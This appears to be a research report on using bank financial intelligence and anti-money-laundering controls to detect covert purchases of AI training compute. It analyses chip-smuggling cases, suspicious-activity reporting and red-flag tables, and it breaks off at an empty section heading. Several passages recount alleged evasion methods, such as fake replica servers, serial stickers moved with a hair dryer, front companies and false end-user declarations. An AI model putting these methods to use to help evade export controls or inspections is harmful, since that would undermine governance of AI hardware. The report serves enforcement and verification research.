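# Financial Intelligence and Anti-Money-Laundering Tools for Detecting Covert Purchases of AI Compute

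## What a covert compute buyer must pay for, and how money-laundering controls work

Financial intelligence is information about payments, accounts and owners that governments collect to find crime and threats to security. Much of it comes from banks. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and some other firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious activity. Legislators first aimed these rules at drug traffickers and other criminals, and later at terrorists. A few researchers have since suggested using them to find people or governments who are secretly assembling the computers needed to train advanced artificial intelligence.

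Training a large AI model requires running many specialised chips together, often for weeks or months. A covert cluster is a group of such chips assembled for training and hidden from the authority entitled to know about it. Depending on the law, that authority might be an export-control office, a national licensing body or a treaty inspectorate. Paying for the cluster leaves records, but it is much less clear whether anyone reading them could tell what the money bought.

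### What the money buys

Chips are the largest expense. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the important ones, and buyers often get them already mounted in servers. A cluster also needs networking equipment, power supplies, cooling, electricity, and either a building or rented space in somebody else's data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check on each other's AI projects, treats the smaller purchases as possible evidence too, since a data centre has many specialised components besides chips and the suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden site. A buyer can avoid all these purchases by renting computing time from a cloud company, which leaves only a recurring bill to trace.

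Chips differ in speed, so researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. This section prices clusters of three sizes.

The smallest cluster is 16 H100e. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would require anything larger to sit in a declared, monitored facility. They chose the number partly because very few individuals own that much hardware and because training on it is slow. 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 arithmetic operations, the level above which the draft bans training. A cluster of 10,000 H100e would take a little over a day.

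That second size, 10,000 H100e, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, a facility of this size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs a cooling plant that looks odd on a building so small. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit inside a 12-metre container. The evidence for the cut-off is thin, since it comes from one open analysis in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. If the cut-off is roughly right, payment records would be most useful for finding smaller clusters, which are hard to identify from above.

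Concealment becomes hard at 100,000 H100e, because the chips and their servers draw around 130 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and the survey estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

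The best public source on prices is a table of smuggling cases in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Dividing the dollar figure by the chip count gives a price for several of the cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or $17,700 each. Three smaller cases, listed as Li Ming, Aperia and Leslie Zhou, all work out at $25,000 per H100e. A case known only as "Mike" involved $180 million for 4,800 H100e, or $37,500 each. Prices differ partly because about half the Supermicro chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model that gives more computing power per dollar.

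| Cluster | Approximate power | Hardware at $17,700 per H100e | Hardware at $37,500 per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 20 kilowatts | $283,000 | $600,000 |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | $177 million | $375 million |
| 100,000 H100e | 130 MW | $1.77 billion | $3.75 billion |

As a check, Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which is inside the range. Actual prices can fall outside it. Epoch AI's figures for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company some of whose chips are missing according to press reports, imply only about $15,300 per H100e, though that dollar value is itself an estimate. The range also reflects manufacturers' prices, and a buyer on the black market pays more. The Zhou hardware cost about $50 million and resold for about $103 million, or $51,500 per H100e. At that rate, a 10,000 H100e cluster would cost $515 million.

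Electricity costs far less than the hardware. A 10 MW facility running all year uses 87,600 megawatt-hours, which at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour costs $7 million, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the hardware cost in the table. Anyone trying to detect a cluster through its payments would therefore look mainly at server purchases.

### From a bank's suspicion to an investigation

AML controls work in sequence, and each depends on the one before. First, when a customer opens an account, the bank checks who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank also tries to identify the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, and records what the company does and what payments to expect from it. Bankers call this process "know your customer", or KYC.

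Next, monitoring software compares transactions with fixed rules and with the customer's own history, and raises an alert when something does not fit. According to *BlazingAML* (2026), a technical paper on detection software, financial institutions still rely mainly on rules. Newer systems look for patterns learned from data. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) points out that these systems often have no stable definition of suspicious behaviour to work from in advance. A payment that is unremarkable alone can become suspicious when viewed alongside a hundred others.

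An alert starts a human review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which software scores the transaction, an analyst sorts the alerts, and compliance staff review the serious ones before the firm files a report with the state. In the United States, that document is a suspicious activity report (SAR). Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the current text of the federal rule, a bank must file within 30 days of detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has no suspect at first. The duty to file starts at $5,000. A single H100 costs several times that, so even the smallest cluster in the table is far above the threshold. The bank must keep the report confidential, including from the customer, and the law protects the bank from being sued for filing.

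Suspicious activity reports (SARs) go to the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs that year and produced about 540 analytical reports for police and other users, or one for every 8,900 SARs. FinCEN's own analysts clearly cannot study most of the SARs, so 464 agencies can search the database directly, and officials ran more than 63 million searches.

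Investigators take over at the last step. The criminal investigation branch of the US tax authority found at least one filing on the main subject in 88.6 per cent of the cases it opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7 per cent of its investigations began with a filing. The database is therefore very useful for learning more about someone already under suspicion, but much less often the reason for the suspicion. For covert compute, this means it is more likely to help investigate a company that a whistleblower has named than to reveal a cluster that nobody has thought to look for.

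The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards that national anti-money-laundering systems follow. The standards also cover terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation, and FATF lists countries that fall short of them.

### Clean money and a hidden purchase

Money laundering hides the origin of money already made from crime. A drug trafficker, for example, wants his cash to look like income from a restaurant, though what he later buys with it may be ordinary. Anti-money-laundering (AML) controls developed to detect this concealment, so banks ask customers where their funds came from and compare their deposits with the business they claim to run.

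Unlike a money launderer, a covert compute buyer may have funds from a legitimate source, such as a profitable company, a bank loan or a state budget. The buyer needs to hide what it is buying and for whom. An ordinary bank transfer shows who paid whom and how much, perhaps with an invoice number, but it need not show that the goods were AI servers or that they would be sent on to a different user. A front company, which is a firm with a real or plausible business that buys for a hidden party, makes the purchase even harder to detect. For example, if a data-centre operator pays a server maker $40 million, the payment looks normal to the operator's bank.

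The closest existing parallel is proliferation financing, which means funding the purchase of goods for weapons of mass destruction. There too the money can be legitimate while the end user is not, and there is some evidence that bank reports can pick up the networks. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* reports that FinCEN used banks' SARs to identify about $9 billion of potential flows in 2024 through networks that move money for Iran outside the formal system. This evidence is limited because the figure includes money moved for any purpose, so we can't tell from it how many weapons purchases the banks recognised. The banks also had Iranian names and patterns to screen for after decades of sanctions.

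### When there is a crime to report

Lawyers call the crime behind laundered money the predicate offence. A later transaction counts as laundering only if such a crime came first, as when a restaurant deposits cash from drug sales. If a covert compute buyer uses clean money and breaks no law by buying the chips, there is no crime for AML rules to apply to.

Banks can still report some transactions without identifying a crime. The US rule covers suspected criminal proceeds, but also transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer, if the bank can find no reasonable explanation. A bakery that wires $5 million to a server distributor could prompt a SAR even if the bank doesn't know what offence might be involved. But an investigator who follows up on the report still needs a possible violation to pursue, and a buyer with a believable technology business may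 never trigger one. How useful this broader reporting is depends on which of three legal situations applies.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips there by the end of 2025. Exporting such chips without a required licence can be a crime. When it is, the smuggler's earnings are criminal proceeds, even if the final customer paid with clean money. The main federal money-laundering statute also goes beyond the textbook definition of laundering, by making it an offence to send even clean money into or out of the country to promote certain crimes, including smuggling goods out of it. AML rules can therefore apply to chip smuggling, mostly to the middlemen.

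Covert compute purchases don't always involve a crime that a bank could report. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so the sale alone gives a bank in Shenzhen no local crime to report. Chinese customers can also generally rent computing power located abroad, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. An American company that secretly builds a 100,000 H100e cluster in Texas for its own use exports nothing.

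A domestic licensing law would reach that company. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would require licences above 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at the half precision common in AI work. At the prices above, hardware at the lower threshold would cost about $2 million to $4 million. An unlicensed cluster would then be illegal, but legislators would still have to make the violation a predicate offence. Even then, the purchase money would be clean, and only the cluster's later earnings would count as proceeds. If legislators wanted help from banks, they would need to require reports on the purchase itself. They could also put the duty on whoever supplies the computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes this for cloud companies, which would have to verify large customers, log their usage and report suspicious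 activity to an oversight body.

Violations of an international agreement are harder to detect when the violator is a government. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to locate its clusters above 16 H100e and submit a register of them. A signatory could pursue private violators through its own licensing law and banks. But if the state itself is hiding a cluster, the chain described above fails, because a suspicious bank officer would be reporting the purchase to the government that made it. Other countries would have to rely on payments that passed through their banks, suppliers within their reach, or spying.

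### Who has proposed using it

The idea has been in the literature since at least 2024, but no one has developed it there at length. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes financial intelligence among ten methods and describes the proposal in two sentences. Banks could be required to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and monitor payments to known chip makers, and governments could compare the results with customs data. The paper classes this as something a state can do without the suspect country's consent, but its main precedent, FinCEN, gets its reports from firms that American law compels to file.

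Its example of success has a similar weakness. In the early 2010s, one bank's SAR led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. That is a classic laundering case involving dirty money, so it offers little evidence about detecting a buyer whose funds are clean. Wasil and colleagues mention evasion through shell companies (companies with no real business, used to hold money or sign contracts) and other ways around financial reporting, but they don't discuss how to counter it.

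Scher and Thiergart (2024) cover financial intelligence even more briefly in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They note that covert AI projects are expensive and might leave a money trail, and they suggest monitoring purchases of raw materials, chips and other data-centre components. They rate the method as highly feasible within a year. They cite only one earlier work on it, the paper by Wasil and colleagues, and do not estimate how large a purchase must be for the method to detect it.

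When Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements in July 2026, they found financial intelligence in only these two. That count is slightly harsh, since the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues spends half a sentence on using sales records and other financial information from chip distributors. But the draft's table rating eleven methods of finding chips at each cluster size doesn't include bank data. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size at which satellites, aircraft and electricity records stop working, but give no such estimate for payments.

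## How restricted AI chips have been bought through front companies

Chip smuggling is the best available test of whether payments can reveal a hidden buyer of AI hardware. Smugglers have bought restricted Nvidia chips worth millions or even billions of dollars while concealing who would use them, and prosecutors in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore have described how some of them allegedly did it. Smugglers are an imperfect comparison for a buyer who builds and hides a cluster in one country, because they have to move servers across a border, which exposes them to customs officers and shippers. The public cases also include only schemes that were detected.

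Much of the detail below is still alleged, and most of the people named here have not been convicted. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which have led to some guilty pleas and judgments.

### The usual route

The smuggler first needs a buyer that a server maker will accept, such as a cloud company or a computer reseller. The maker asks that buyer who will use the servers and where, because exports to China need a licence. In most of the cases, the main deception is a false answer to these questions. The maker then ships the servers to a country where the smuggler can repack them and send them on to China.

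Malaysia and Singapore were useful transit points because exporters could generally send chips there without a licence until the US government announced a change in November 2026. EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles case, the shipping papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* (2026) describes three defendants who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian supplier to ship through Thailand. Houston prosecutors allege that, before export, workers at an American warehouse stripped the Nvidia markings from equipment and relabelled it as SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist.

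Money and servers move in opposite directions along this chain. The Chinese customer pays a middleman, the middleman funds the front company, and the front company pays the maker. That last payment looks ordinary to the maker's bank. A bank nearer the customer might see money arriving from China, but it would have no reason to know what the front company had told the maker. To recognise the lie, someone has to compare the money from China with the end-user declaration, which banks don't normally receive.

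### Supermicro and "Company-1"

The largest prosecution became public in March 2026. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors accuse three men of diverting servers made by Supermicro, which is not a defendant. Wally Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Steven Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for the firm's own use.

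Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It is less certain how much of the rest reached China, so Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted in total.

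*Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, while *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) dates it to around 2024. By either account, the scheme ran for more than a year.

In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team checked on the customer by visiting the storage sites, where it recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team was looking at non-working replicas. According to EconoTimes, the indictment also describes one auditor as away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

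The US Commerce Department did its own inspection that December, and the defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them between machines and boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Both inspections relied on the look of a server and the number on its label, which are easier to fake than a customer's running costs. In a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, prosecutors allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used the quantities it was ordering. Epoch AI puts those orders at about 80,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the rate implied by the H100 figures in the previous section, they would draw more than 100 MW, and a year's electricity would cost over $70 million at $80 per megawatt-hour.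 A company running the chips would pay bills of that size, either directly or through a data centre.

A bank could in principle notice that Company-1 was spending billions on servers and almost nothing on power. But it would have to be Company-1's own bank, probably in Southeast Asia, and its staff would need to know roughly how much power AI servers use. Company-1 might also have had a believable excuse, such as a delay in finishing the building.

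The prosecutors did not say in their announcement how the Chinese customers paid Company-1 or which banks were involved. The original charges were conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, and did not include money laundering.

Freifeld reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The four counts included conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the charges announced in March. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. Two of his accounts at Taishin Bank are frozen, but the freeze came after the servers had gone. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large, so the allegations against them are unproven.

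### Front companies in Tampa, California and Taiwan

Janford Realtor is the smallest of the main cases and looks like the easiest for a bank to catch. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that it acted as the buyer for chips bound for China, although it had never completed a property deal. Epoch AI attributes 400 A100s to the case. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, so these amount to 126 H100e, still almost eight times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

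A bank that had recorded Janford as an estate agent could have asked why it was buying processors. EconoTimes covers the case briefly and doesn't report whether any bank did, how the buyers paid or what started the investigation. It also counts pleas and judgments without specifying which came from this case, so the charges are best treated as unproven.

Earthmade Computer had a much better cover, since it was a real computer reseller in City of Industry, California. Federal agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China during 2023 and 2024. At the prices in the previous section, $300 million would buy between 8,000 and 17,000 H100e, enough for a cluster near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

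IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), a news agency report, includes the most detailed payment trail of the American cases covered here. From January to October 2024, Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Shippers usually charge for moving goods, so it is odd for two of them to pay a reseller enough to buy the cargo. Earthmade's bank could have noticed this without knowing anything about chips, though Earthmade could have replied that the shippers were collecting payment for customers.

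One order shows how the scheme allegedly worked. In January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors say the packing list identified them as containing controlled chips. In March an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China, so at least one official apparently knew this more than two years before the arrest. Neither IANS nor *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) explains why the co-conspirator sent the email or what the official did with it.

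Lui is also charged with conspiring to launder money. The reports don't include the legal theory behind this charge, but US law bans sending even legally earned money into the United States to promote smuggling, which would fit payments like these. All three charges against him are unproven.

The Taiwanese case concerns 130 servers containing B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of the servers had reached China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the defendants had to get past controls at Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary, which sold these systems only to approved buyers who signed an agreement not to resell them to customers in places such as China. An order of eight or more servers was also supposed to trigger an on-site inspection.

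A trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech obtained approved status and declared that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. It ordered them through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor. This route reportedly limited Supermicro's own checks on the buyer. If the money took the same path as the order, Supermicro's bank would have seen a payment from the company's regular distributor and none from Flying Tiger. These charges are unproven too.

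Inspecting orders above a certain size helps only if the inspectors look for signs of diversion. Epoch AI cites press reporting on a broker known as William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff. They came to make sure that the expensive equipment was properly installed. The visit doesn't seem to have stopped the deal, since Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips in its table of diverted hardware.

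### Singapore's laundering charges

Singapore's prosecutors have gone furthest in applying money-laundering law to AI servers, in a case centred on Aperia International and two related companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three Aperia officers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers it bought. Epoch AI estimates the hardware at about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million.

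In July 2026 police announced the first laundering charges, which were fairly conventional. Alan Wei, one of the officers, allegedly put S$38 million of criminal benefits towards a S$55 million (about US$43 million) bungalow and took S$3.2 million of such benefits into his personal accounts. The other two officers, Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon, each face a charge over about S$1 million. Police barred any sale of the bungalow and also seized S$1 million from bank accounts. AML systems screen for this kind of spending, but it happens after the chips are sold and points to the middlemen rather than to whoever has the chips.

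EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the charges of 13 November 2026 concern 917 servers that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global faces 35, or one per transaction. Shi Bingzhe, who was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer, faces all 41 for allegedly consenting to the purchases.

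The legal argument is that if Aperia's officers lied to suppliers about the end user to get the servers, they committed fraud by false representation, a crime in Singapore. That fraud would be the predicate offence, and the servers would be benefits of the crime, much as stolen goods are, even if Aperia paid full price for them. A 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime makes it an offence to acquire such property with reasonable grounds to believe it came from crime. Superphi and NJ Global allegedly had those grounds.

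This avoids the problem of clean money. Superphi and NJ Global could have paid with honestly earned funds and still be guilty, because the tainted property is what they received. As the charges are framed, prosecutors also don't need to prove a breach of American export law or trace the servers to China, which helps because the servers' final destination has been hard to establish. *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (Free Malaysia Today, April 2026) reported that suppliers' servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but that it was unclear whether they stayed there.

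The same reasoning could apply to a covert cluster if its buyer lied to the server maker, but not if the buyer truthfully named itself as the end user and hid the cluster only from a regulator, because it would not have deceived the server maker. Prosecutors must also show that the later purchaser had reason to suspect the fraud. No court has yet ruled on the November charges, and Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

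The individual payments probably would not have stood out. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values the purchases at more than US$100 million, an average of 22 servers and at least $2.4 million per transaction. Those are ordinary sums for a company that deals in servers. A bank might have wondered why a firm with "Financial" in its name was buying servers 35 times in under a year, but none of the public accounts mentions a bank asking.

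A fourth man, Li Ming, allegedly ran a separate purchase through a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In November 2023 he told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was one of its employees. The Singapore Police Force says he controlled the company. He also faces a charge of helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account. Police haven't described the transactions in that account, which might be the most interesting financial evidence in the case.

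### What first exposed the schemes

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip that servers which might contain Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps further, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country. It might have come from an employee, a competitor or someone at a bank.

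The tip seems to have worked quickly. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud By False* (2026), the investigation of 22 people and companies began in February 2025. Prosecutors charged the first three men that month, and the alleged false statements stopped the same month.

The American cases are less clear. Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what first made them suspect Company-1. Epoch AI notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. BIS therefore had suspicions early on, but its reasons aren't public. Press reports on Earthmade don't identify what prompted suspicion either, nor does EconoTimes' brief summary of the Taiwanese indictment.

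None of these accounts describes an investigation that began with a bank report. This is only weak evidence against banks as the first line of detection, because SARs are confidential and prosecutors would not normally mention one even if it had started the case. American tax investigators often find filings on the people they investigate, so it would be surprising if no bank had ever filed on any of these firms. Perhaps banks did file reports, but nobody connected them to chips until someone else raised the alarm.

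Lui was arrested two years after the last reported payment from the Malaysian shippers. An investigation that slow would probably identify a covert developer long after training had finished.

### How much smuggling nobody sees

Epoch AI's median estimate is that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate includes schemes that never became public. It combines two methods, one that starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another that starts from the black market inside China.

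Epoch AI's first method starts with public allegations totalling about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90 per cent of that comes from two entries, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The Megaspeed entry is especially uncertain because it rests on press reports, and EconoTimes reports that Singapore has since found insufficient evidence to establish offences by the company's former chief executive. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

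That last step depends on a detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that is eventually discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent. Its report's main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

The choice matters a great deal. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, which at a 25 per cent detection rate implies that roughly 130,000 H100e of actual smuggling had been detected. If that were only 10 per cent of the total, smugglers would have moved 1.3 million. At 60 per cent they would have moved about 220,000, and at 80 per cent about 160,000. (These are rough figures, since medians in a simulation don't multiply exactly.)

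Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its figure partly on estimates that authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud, reasoning that chip smuggling also involves financial deception. The comparison is reasonable but loose. Tax offices and auditors routinely examine accounts, while no one routinely checks where a reseller's servers end up. But AI servers are bulky, carry serial numbers and come from a handful of makers, which may make them easier to find than undeclared income. It is therefore hard to say whether the borrowed figure is too high or too low.

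The black-market method multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the volume each one handles, so it doesn't need a detection rate. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e, close to the first result, but its range of 230,000 to 2.3 million is even wider. An outside estimate by the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria is 452,000, but it isn't fully independent because it builds on an earlier study that Epoch AI also used for its black-market model.

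Even if the detection rate is correct, it overstates how well the authorities can stop a purchase. Epoch AI counts a shipment as detected whenever it comes to light, including when journalists discover it or when investigators catch a smuggler and trace years of old deals. If the median rate of 25 per cent is right, the chance that a bank would recognise a purchase while the servers were still in the warehouse must be lower, but the public cases don't show how much lower.

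## Suspicious-activity reports from banks

Since 2022 the US government has asked banks to look for payments linked to export-control evasion. In September 2023 FinCEN published an analysis of about a year of the resulting reports. This analysis is the best public evidence on whether banks can spot hidden buyers of technology, although it concerns Russia and not AI chips.

### What a bank sees in a server payment

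Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur orders 27 AI servers from a Californian reseller for $7.6 million, about the size of the Earthmade order described above, and pays by wire. The company's bank sends a message with the payer's name, address and account number, the amount, the date, and the names of the recipient and its bank. There is also a free-text field for the reason for payment. The company might write "IT equipment" there, or only an invoice number, and it doesn't have to say where the servers will run. (FinCEN dropped a plan in November 2026 to collect identifying details on smaller cross-border transfers, as reported in Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, but banks already collect them for payments of this size.)

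The reseller's bank sees what looks like an ordinary sale. The bank in Kuala Lumpur is better placed to ask why a trading company needs AI servers, but it would report any suspicion to Malaysia's financial intelligence unit, not to FinCEN.

If the buyer's and seller's banks hold no accounts with each other, the money passes through a correspondent bank, which holds accounts for other banks and moves payments between them. Dollar payments usually go through a correspondent in the United States, even when both companies are abroad. FinCEN's 2023 *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* found that companies supplying Russia from places such as Hong Kong and Turkey often paid this way. An American bank can therefore report on a sale between a Taiwanese distributor and a Malaysian front company. But neither company is its customer, so its staff must judge the sale from the payment message and whatever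 they can find online. If one company in China pays another in yuan, no American bank sees the payment.

A bank learns most about a sale when it finances it through a letter of credit, a promise by the buyer's bank to pay once the seller produces documents showing that it has shipped the goods. These are usually an invoice and a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo). According to *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert* (2022), the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the first American alert, the bank may also hold an end-use certificate, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. The bank could learn from these documents that the goods were AI servers.

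The documents could be false, though, and banks don't inspect the goods. Smugglers in the Houston case allegedly declared chips as "adapters" and "contactor controllers", according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a review by another law firm, Morrison Foerster. Many companies also trade without letters of credit, and the review doesn't mention any in the three chip cases it covers.

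### The joint notices and their key terms

FinCEN and BIS have issued three joint notices asking banks to look for export-control evasion. The June 2022 notice followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and covered exports to Russia and Belarus. It listed 22 red flags and goods of special concern, from aircraft parts to integrated circuits. Crowell & Moring thought it was the first public guidance of its kind. In May 2023 the agencies added nine priority customs codes (numbers that identify types of goods on customs forms) for components Russia wanted for its weapons. Wire messages don't normally include customs codes, so the codes mostly help banks that hold trade documents.

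The November 2023 notice from FinCEN and BIS, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), extended the request to the rest of the world and listed 13 red flags. The agencies told banks to check available descriptions of goods for "disruptive" technologies, including AI chips and graphics processing units (GPUs).

The agencies also created two key terms, codes that let investigators find related reports among millions of others. Banks use FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS for Russian cases and FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT for all others. A bank officer enters the term in a field for notes to FinCEN and again in the narrative, where the officer explains what looked suspicious. For Russian cases, FinCEN also asked for the product's industry code and the method of payment.

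The report then goes to FinCEN. The bank generally can't send a copy to BIS. Crowell & Moring says BIS is not among the agencies that may receive reports directly from banks. BIS gets them through FinCEN, and its agents compare the names with BIS's own enforcement data.

A key term helps only if the bank recognises that exports might be involved. A bank officer who sees a Florida estate agent receive millions of dollars from China might report possible laundering through property and leave the term out. BIS's agents would then probably find the report only if they already had the company's name.

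### Which red flags fit AI hardware

The table below compares the main red flags in the June 2022 and November 2023 notices with the chip cases.

| Red flag | Fit with AI hardware | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goods don't suit the buyer's line of business | Good: Janford was supposedly an estate agent | The bank must know what the goods are |
| The final recipient is a shipping or trading company | Good: shipping companies allegedly paid Earthmade | Honest resellers use such companies too |
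| The buyer has little or no web presence | Fair, for shell companies | Earthmade was a real reseller |
| The customer won't identify the end user or owner | Fair | Smugglers allegedly gave false answers instead |
| Payment moves to another country at the last minute | Fair, for smuggling | Doesn't apply to a domestic buyer |
| The customer pays far above the market price | Weak | The mark-up may come later, on resale in China |
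| The name or address resembles that of a listed party | Weak | Only finds links to parties already known |
| The customer buys ships or luxury goods | None | Specific to sanctions on Russia |

Another red flag from June 2022, large purchases of low-technology goods, could apply to Nvidia servers if they are misclassified. Morrison Foerster reports that the owners of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, allegedly misclassified controlled chips as low-technology products. A bank might notice that the price was unusually high for such goods.

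Warnings about transit countries need more updating. The June 2022 notice named 18 common transshipment points for goods going to Russia. The list included Singapore and Taiwan but not Malaysia or Thailand, which appear in several of the chip cases. In the November 2023 notice, the agencies referred banks to BIS's country guidance instead.

Since 19 November 2026 BIS has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a bank knows that a sale to Malaysia involves AI servers, it now has a much simpler check to make: whether the exporter has a licence or qualifies for the exception. Smugglers may, however, switch to a country outside these five.

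Many of these red flags depend on the goods crossing a border. If an American company secretly built a cluster in Texas, its bank could still notice an odd line of business, evasive answers or a missing website. An established technology company would probably show none of these signs.

### BIS's warnings about chips and data centres

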